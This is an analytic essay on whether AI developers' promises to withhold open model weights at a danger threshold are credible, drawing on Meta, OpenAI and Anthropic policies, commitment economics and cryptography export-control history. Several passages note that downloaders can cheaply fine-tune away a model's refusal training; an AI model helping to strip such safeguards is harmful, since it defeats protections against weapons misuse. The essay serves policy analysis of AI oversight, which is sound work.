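# Can openness policies credibly commit to stopping at a danger threshold?

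## What do developers promise to do when openness becomes dangerous?

An openness policy is a developer's or institution's stated rule on what it publishes and under what conditions. In artificial intelligence, the debate is mostly about publishing the models themselves. Some companies let anyone download their models, and some of those companies' leaders have said they would withhold a model if it became too dangerous to release. The level of capability or risk at which they would have to do so is a danger threshold. Whether such a promise is credible depends first on what the companies have promised, which is often very little.

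### Weights, hosted models and papers

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mainly of huge sets of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers, at great expense, until the model produces useful answers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights capture what the model has learned and define how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

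A developer can publish that file. Microsoft (2026), in an open letter on American AI, described open-weight models as ones "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Company leaders often call this "open source", although that term traditionally also covers the training data and code, which many "open" AI releases leave out. When Mark Zuckerberg refers to open-sourcing a model in the quotations below, he means publishing its weights.

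The usual alternative to releasing the weights is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests and get answers back. A developer can also publish a paper that explains how it built a system and what the system can do. Readers of the paper would still need the data, chips and money to build the system themselves, while anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free.

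These forms of release differ most when someone discovers a problem afterwards. A company that hosts its model can retrain it, block a user, watch for misuse or switch it off. In 2026, for example, US export controls temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from the AI company Anthropic. The newsletter writer Zvi mentioned the episode that August in *AI #179 Part 2*, while discussing a proposed legal requirement, and noted that open-weight models cannot have a kill switch.

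Releasing a model's weights has "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. People copy the file and pass it on, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Nor do the model's safeguards reliably survive release. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusals by training the model further on new examples, known as fine-tuning. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident. Licences are a poor substitute because developers have little means of enforcing them against strangers. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models had served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

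Microsoft's letter argues for publishing weights on economic grounds, saying that start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Willison (2026) counted 235 companies backing the letter and read it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights. He also highlighted its argument that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and users can misuse them. A developer can accept these arguments about today's models and still think that some future model would be too dangerous to release openly. Holding both views leads developers to promise that they will stop later.

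### What they have said

The oldest of these statements is in the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it wrote that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" as time went on. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, presented the Charter's full text to a US House subcommittee on 18 April as OpenAI's strategy director, and urged other companies to commit themselves publicly to standards too. OpenAI repeated the quoted statement in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), when it announced that it was withholding the weights of its text generator GPT-2.

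The verb is "expect", though. OpenAI was forecasting its own behaviour, and a forecast can turn out wrong without anybody having broken a promise.

Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came closer to a promise six years later, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models. In an interview on 18 April 2024 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg*), he told Dwarkesh Patel that he was strongly inclined towards open-sourcing but had not committed to releasing everything. He said that if there is some qualitative change in what a model can do, and "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't."

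By July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", but he didn't explain what that would involve. On 10 August 2026 he published a letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which argued for humility about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, but that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge, then we should adjust our strategy". He also announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer, and that a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks.

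The 2024 and 2026 statements differ in scope. In the 2024 interview Zuckerberg was talking about Meta's own releases, while the "we" of the 2026 letter seems to include the rest of the industry and perhaps governments. Even so, the trigger for action changed markedly, from something a model could do, which a developer might in principle discover before release, to harm that had begun to happen. Waiting for harm is risky with a hosted model, but the developer can still withdraw it. By the time an open model causes harm, it is already on other people's computers, and any strategy the developer then adopts can apply only to later models. Özcan and colleagues had warned a year before the letter that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far was no evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

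### The parts of a stopping rule

The promise is a stopping rule, and a complete rule has five parts. The trigger is the finding that requires the developer to stop. The measurement is the procedure for determining whether the trigger has occurred. The decider is the person or body that rules on the result. The action is what the developer must stop doing, and for how long. The consequence is what the developer loses if it doesn't stop.

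A complete rule could be short. Suppose a company announced that an outside laboratory would retrain each new model to stop refusing requests, then test it on a fixed set of laboratory problems in virology. If novices with the model got more than twice as far as novices with a search engine, the board would have to keep the weights private for at least a year. If the company published them anyway, it would forfeit a billion-dollar bond. Every number in this invented rule is debatable, but outsiders could tell whether the company had kept its word.

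Zuckerberg's 2024 statement is much worse. He named a trigger, the "qualitative change", but when Patel asked for an example, he replied that this was hard to answer in the abstract. He then suggested focusing less on which behaviours a model shows than on which of them Meta would be unable to mitigate. That test makes sense for a social network, where Meta built AI systems to spot 18 or 19 categories of harmful behaviour and can keep improving them because it runs the platforms. It makes less sense for a model that other people have downloaded, because Meta does not run their copies.

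Patel immediately pointed out that somebody could fine-tune the mitigation away, giving the example of a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue, then turned to the danger of one institution having far stronger AI than everybody else. The trigger is therefore ambiguous for open-weight models, because it depends on whether a mitigation counts when a downloader can remove it. If it counts, hardly any model would ever be too dangerous to publish, but if it doesn't, Meta might have to stop at the first model with a seriously dangerous skill.

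On measurement, he spoke only of observing how models behave, with help from the outsiders who study Meta's open releases. Meta itself would decide whether a model was too dangerous. "We'll make our assessment", he told the Dwarkesh Podcast. But he had also said that Meta expected to benefit from the innovations openness would bring, so the company would be judging its own case. The promised action, not open-sourcing the model, is clear but limited. He named no penalty for breaking the promise, and it is hard to see what could trigger one, because without a stated danger level or a test, nobody outside the company could show that Meta had broken it.

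Zuckerberg's answer came from an interview rather than a policy document, and Meta also has a written safety framework. There is also a case for keeping such promises loose. Zuckerberg argued that nobody should be dogmatic about a technology whose direction is so hard to predict. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), made a similar argument in *Our principles*. He wrote that the company had once been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights, which in retrospect he called "a misplaced worry". A precise rule written in 2019 might well have guarded against the wrong thing. Altman proposed instead to keep updating the company's positions and to be open about when, how and why its principles change, but a developer that can rewrite its rule at any time has promised little more than to explain the changes.

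Meta's 2026 letter improves on one of the five parts. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He did not include the criteria. He also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, which leaves some doubt about how long its directors could resist him.

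### What exactly stops

People who discuss these promises often run together three different actions: stopping publication, stopping development, and carrying on with more safeguards.

In 2024, Zuckerberg described no longer publishing model weights. This promise would not prevent the developer from using the model, selling hosted access to it or training a stronger one. OpenAI's 2018 statement also covers only publication.

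The Charter has a separate clause about development, which uses the word "commit" where the company had written "expect" about publishing. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values if it comes close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The clause gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2026, Altman wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI and others would have to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he did not say what would trigger these periods.

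The most common arrangement in frontier safety frameworks is to proceed with safeguards. These frameworks are written policies in which a developer links dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models to the protections they require. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, though most risk-management measures remain voluntary. They also report that several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

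In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI explained that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. Even at the Critical level, then, work halts only while safeguards are inadequate. This now matters in practice because OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR compared several developers' policies and found that they too call for halting development or deployment when the developer's protections fall short.

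Continuing with safeguards is a much weaker option for a developer of open weights, who cannot monitor the copies or ban a user. Users can also remove the model's refusal training. The developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Zuckerberg suggested to Patel, and can test the model before release. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines calls such testing imperfect but essential, and rejects releasing weights indiscriminately. When those measures are not enough, the developer has to withhold the weights or accept the risk.

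In the 2026 letter, Zuckerberg described leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves as the most dangerous scenario for human control over AI, however responsible their reasons sound. Meta would be doing this if it stopped publishing its models but kept developing them. Anyone who shares his view will therefore always have a reason to think it is too early to stop publishing.

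### Four questions for the record

Promises to stop are older than AI, and other fields have had longer to keep or break theirs. Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. Did anyone state the line in advance? A general expectation of publishing less, like OpenAI's in 2018, does not count as a line, because no particular discovery would show that the company had reached it.
2. Did the people responsible recognise that they had reached it? Özcan and colleagues fear that, for want of early tracking and evaluation, the world may notice a dangerous threshold only after a model past it is already out and in use for harm.
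3. Did they honour the stop? They may instead have moved the line, reinterpreted it, or added safeguards where they had promised a halt.
4. Did the stop come in time to matter? A developer can keep its word to the letter and prevent nothing, if its previous release was already dangerous enough or a competitor has published an equivalent model.

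## Why is a promise to stop later hard to believe now?

Even if a developer publishes a complete stopping rule, with a clear trigger, a fair test and a named decision-maker, outsiders still have to guess what it will do when a model reaches the danger threshold. By then the developer has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and it has already benefited from any goodwill the promise earned. The promise is a credible commitment only if others can expect the developer to keep it then, because it would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Economists developed much of this theory between the 1950s and the 1970s with house sales and inflation in mind, and it applies fairly well to model weights.

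### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing, because both of them know that he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim is now true and the seller can believe it.

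A promise is easier to believe when others can enforce it. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Similarly, a developer whose openness policy has no legal force keeps its options open but gives outsiders less reason to rely on the policy.

A promiser can also stake its reputation, but Schelling said this requires the public to know both what it promised and what it then did. The limits also have to be objective, since any room for judgement gives the promiser a way out. His example was the US agency that ran Marshall Plan aid to Europe, which announced in 1950 that countries with sound policies would get more money and the others less. The agency had not settled the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished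 anyone, and the plan was not very believable. Zuckerberg's 2024 promise to withhold a model after some "qualitative change" also lacks an objective limit that the public could check.

### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best option when the planner announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it says it will never pay for dams and levees. But people can see that once the houses are up, protecting them will be sensible. They build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees.

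In a two-period model, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so a government choosing the best π₂ ignores the effect that expectations of π₂ had on x₁. Kydland and Prescott showed that the resulting policy is optimal only if that effect is zero, or if changes in x₁ make no difference to the overall outcome.

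This problem can arise without bad faith. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the case against discretion does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil", and their planner has full knowledge and wants what is best for the public. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought the surprising part of their result was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. So a developer's sincerity, which outsiders often argue about, is only part of the question, because a sincere developer can face the same choice in two years and honestly conclude that release has become the best option.

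Start-ups and universities build on a company's open-weight models, expecting it to release more. The more of them do so, the more damage the company would cause by stopping, and the easier it becomes to argue that stopping would be irresponsible.

### If-then commitments

In AI, the best-known attempt to write such promises down is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. He called the capability a tripwire, and his example was the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent for someone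 with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

Karnofsky also considered a version for open models that would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model with the tripwire capability. He left open whether that would be wise, because open models have especially large benefits.

Promises to stop at a danger threshold appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can sign the same text. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon get protections soon, while those who think it is remote agree to little more than running tests. This makes the promises easier to obtain, but it also means that some signatories never expect to have to stop, and they may reconsider the agreement if the threshold is reached.

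Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to be useful for trying out tests and protections, but he did not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also suggested an "escape clause" that would let a developer stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building more capable models.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a model has reached the danger threshold, and releasing it is worth 10 to the developer. The developer would lose 4 in reputation by breaking its promise. The release would also do an expected 100 of harm to society, but the developer would bear only 2 of that, because most of the victims would be strangers with no claim on it. The developer would gain 10 and lose 6 by releasing the model, so it releases it.

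An outside penalty changes the choice if it is greater than 4. A vague rule weakens the deterrent. If the rule is so loose that there is only a one-in-four chance that outsiders will agree the model reached the threshold, the expected loss of reputation falls from 4 to 1. Any expected penalty that depends on proving the breach also falls to a quarter of its size.

| Situation | Gain | Reputation lost | Own share of harm | Expected penalty | Net gain from releasing |
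|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line, no penalty | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Clear line, penalty of 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Vague line, no penalty | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Vague line, penalty of 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 5.75 |

With the vague line, the developer would stop only if the penalty exceeded 28. A clear trigger therefore matters a great deal, even to someone who cares mainly about punishment. The penalty must also be hard to cancel. Schelling pointed out that the house seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet.

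With the same numbers, a developer might want to bind itself. Suppose that being believed is worth 9, because good staff join, partners sign up and lawmakers hold off. A developer that could make a binding promise would gain the 9 and stop at the danger threshold. It would prefer this to making no promise and releasing the model, which would bring only 8, the gain of 10 minus its 2 of the harm. But once it has the 9, releasing the model brings in another 4. Outsiders who can work this out won't trust the developer from the start, so it doesn't get the 9, because it has no way to prove that it would stop.

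### The value of waiting

If a developer promises to stop once the evidence is clear, it will often stop too late to prevent an act that nobody can undo. The economics of investment explains why. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, described a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300 on average, which looks like a good investment. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the opportunity is worth $386. Waiting is worth $86 more because the firm avoids building the factory if the price falls.

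The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1982) found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait to invest until a project's benefits are twice its cost. When economists apply the idea to public decisions, they call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring society 30 units of benefit, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing would also do 200 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 30 − 20 = 10 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits to 24. The developer would then publish only if the model proved safe, so waiting is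 worth 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 on average, more than twice as much as publishing today.

The developer might prefer to publish immediately rather than wait, even though it knows everything that society knows. If it receives 10 of the 30 in benefits and bears 2 per cent of any harm, publishing today is worth 9.6 to it and waiting is worth only 7.2.

Waiting is sometimes the worse choice. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting then outweighs the risk of regret. In the weights example, a year of testing that revealed nothing would leave society with 4 instead of 10. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) emphasises in its model of open-weight release that withholding also achieves less if an adversary already has an adequate substitute.

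A separate argument for postponing the pause is that stronger models will make safety research more productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early period of learning with a later one. In that comparison, postponing is worthwhile only if stronger models do make the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded. Even then, it provides no protection against hazards that arise before the pause. Developers who promise to stop later therefore need to justify the delay, which they seldom do.

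### Failing without an open breach

A developer can usually abandon a promise without announcing that it is breaking its word. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, so its promise concerned training and deployment rather than open release. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund reviewed the changes for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

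A company can avoid a breach by redefining the trigger. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously defined the higher threshold this way. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, along with a promise to make an "affirmative case" when a model reached it that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

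A developer can also amend the policy before it binds. Anthropic's original escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The third version removed the pause commitment. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He wanted to make the change early because he thought dropping the promise at the last moment would send a worse signal.

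In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The same commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions. Both are right, and the problem with promises of this type is that people rely on them even when the text allows the company to revise them.

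A promise to stop is also harder to believe when whoever decides whether to stop profits from release. Karnofsky wrote that if Anthropic had declared a model to be over one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have forced it to pause or slow down alone, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. A harsher consequence gives a developer more reason to stop, but also more reason to misread the test results if it interprets them itself.

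Evidence about a model's risk is often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called the range between these two findings a grey zone and thought it could be vast. A decider who wants to release a model can stay in that zone for a long time without saying anything false.

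Finally, the developer can weaken the required action. Version 3.0 changed protecting the weights against theft by states from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. Sometimes the policy includes a weaker option from the start. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which said that if a model reached a threshold before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. An open-weight developer with a similar clause could respond to a dangerous result by adding more refusal training, which downloaders can remove, and then publishing the weights.

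### When unenforced promises hold

The theory so far may rule out too much, since people and companies keep unenforceable promises every day. Schelling argued that they do so because they expect to deal with each other again, and future trust is worth more to them than what they could gain by cheating once. He imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither wants to go first. If they split their gifts into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each payment gives the other side a reason to continue.

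A promise to stop is easier to believe from a patient developer. In the worked example, the 4 in lost reputation could represent a loss of 1 every year from now on, for a developer that discounts the future at 25 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the same yearly loss is worth 10. Releasing would then cost the developer 12 and bring in 10, so it would keep its promise without any outside penalty. A company that expects to be around for decades therefore has much more reason to protect its name than one that believes the next two years will decide everything.

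Staff can also hold a company to its word. Karnofsky credits the old RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. Many busy teams had to help with that work, and they did so partly because everybody knew the company had publicly declared the goal. When people proposed weakening a protection, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next report. Karnofsky is describing his own employer and a policy he worked on, and nobody can know what would have happened in 2025 without it. But it is plausible that staff can enforce a promise this way without a court or regulator.

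This track record also has limits as evidence. The promise that worked was ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic could keep it without giving up a model. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. One reason to agree with him is that a danger threshold, by design, applies when models are most capable, which is also when they are likely to be most valuable. A good record on small promises is weaker evidence that a company will keep one that would require giving up far more.

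Rigid rules also have drawbacks. Karnofsky argues that a rule based on a bad prediction makes it harder to do the right thing later, though one based on a good prediction makes it harder to do wrong. Staff who think a requirement is pointless may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, but on balance they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the same revision as a question of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises.

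Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker deviated, and suggested that changes take effect only after a two-year delay, except in emergencies. They also noted that a plan can depend on facts nobody knows yet, provided people will be able to observe them. A developer could therefore say in advance which experimental results would lead it to raise or lower the threshold. This would let it respond to new evidence without being free to choose its interpretation afterwards.

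### Telling a revision from an evasion

Outsiders can judge a change to a developer's stopping rule partly by its timing, even though they can't see the developer's motives. A change made long before any model approaches the danger threshold deserves more trust than one made between a test and a launch. Outsiders can also ask what new evidence the developer has offered for the change, and whether people with no stake in the release can examine it. If the developer is changing the rule because it has learned more, then over several revisions, some changes should make the rule stricter.

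It helps if the developer publishes what the old rule would have required for its current model, so that everyone can see what the change permits. The other facts to look for are who approved the change, how much notice they gave, and whether they replaced the part they removed with something similarly strong.

Version 3.0 of the RSP does fairly well on some of these tests. Anthropic made the change openly and, in Karnofsky's view, before it had gone ahead with any high-risk system. It kept its existing protections and added regular public risk reports. The revision does badly on other tests. The pause commitment only got weaker from one version to the next, and the main new evidence was the company's own experience with the policy, which outsiders could not check. Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The revision looks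 like an honest withdrawal of a promise that was never very credible. That is better than a concealed breach, but it does little for the people who, according to some LessWrong commenters, had made career decisions based on the promise.

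## Did limits on publishing and exporting cryptography hold?

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s, the US government tried to limit what American researchers published about it and what American companies sold abroad. Some of these limits were requests, and others carried criminal penalties. One limit in the 1990s was a number that anybody could check, unlike Zuckerberg's "qualitative change".

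Unlike an AI developer that promises to restrain itself, the government was setting limits for other people. But it also had to decide, year after year, whether to keep a threshold as doing so became harder.

### A warning to the engineers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper on public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, cryptography had been almost entirely a government field. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, was furious. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in *Stanford* magazine, cites an internal NSA history showing that the agency considered the technique classified, even though it accepted that the two men had seen no classified material.

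In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that publishing articles on encryption might break arms export rules. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to host a symposium on related work. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

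Hellman had already asked the agency's staff which areas of research he should avoid, and they wouldn't tell him. They may have had a good reason, since a list of sensitive topics would have interested foreign governments too, but without such a list researchers couldn't know what to avoid.

Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally publish, and that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted but could not go to jail for him. The lawyer thought a tenured professor could cope better than students with a long court case, so Hellman presented his students' work himself at the symposium on 10 October 1977, while two of them stood next to him on the stage. The government took no action in response.

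It was probably too late for restrictions to do anything useful. In August, *Scientific American* had described RSA, a public-key system invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The inventors had offered a technical report to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

### Review by invitation

Inman sought a law that would restrict cryptographic research as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear secrets, but Congress did not want one. The government could still impose secrecy on patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order warning that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles. The office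 gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, created the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because they had no security clearances and so couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. Denning (1981) published the *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* in the *Communications of the ACM*.

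Under the group's plan, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any request for changes, deletions or delay, and would explain the request as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could publish regardless of the review's outcome.

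Davida, who had recent personal experience to draw on, was the group's only dissenter. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government controls.

Some researchers already had such an obligation under their funding terms. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation gave Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, a grant on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and delay publishing them for up to 60 days. When the foundation proposed similar terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest, MIT objected and negotiated different wording.

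Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the voluntary procedure. It thought two had implications for national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone. The procedure lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

Most authors gave up nothing by taking part, so the record is weak evidence of what they would have done with a major discovery. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it disliked that journals' reviewers would be reading a manuscript at the same time as its own staff. Voluntary review also suited a very small field, in which only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year.

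### A threshold in bits

The government had more success controlling products. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that officials soon realised they could control the use of cryptography even if they couldn't control research. Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography and both worked for a computer company, so they were hardly neutral, but they give the agencies' interests a fair amount of space.

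After the Second World War the US government classed all cryptography as a munition. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was often impossible for a company that sold through dealers. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading software company, to speed up export licensing for products that used either of two approved methods with keys no longer than 40 bits.

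A key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. In a brute-force attack, the attacker tries every possible key until one works. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to crack a 40-bit key. At that speed, the longer keys would take as follows.

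| Key length | Possible keys | Time for a 1992 personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

These figures assume that the attacker has one computer and that it never gets faster. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a search that took a month in 1992 takes about 18 hours in 2000. A government that leaves the limit at 40 bits therefore requires weaker protection every year. The practical effect of any danger threshold set as a fixed technical number can change in the same way.

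Key length was easy to measure, but it also failed to distinguish civilian products from military ones. Officials used it to let companies sell civilian products while keeping military ones at home, but a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

The export limits nevertheless had a large effect, including inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone.

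The government raised the limit slowly. In the autumn of 1996 it offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys. In September 1998 it abandoned that plan early and relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in general. Later that year it persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to free mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. By then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys. Under new US rules that came into force on 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor.

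### What wore the limit down

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for over a year, and in January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without explaining why.

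Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the government's decision not to prosecute. MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government didn't try to stop the book, presumably because the First Amendment protects books. But if anyone could mail the printed code abroad and scan it back into a computer, prosecuting someone for sending it electronically made little sense.

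Meanwhile, people were breaking keys in public. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 computers to find the 40-bit key protecting a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took eight days. By January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. That June, volunteers who had pooled their computers over the internet found a 56-bit key. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small digital rights charity, found another in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later, the government freed exports of 56-bit encryption, which a small charity could by then break.

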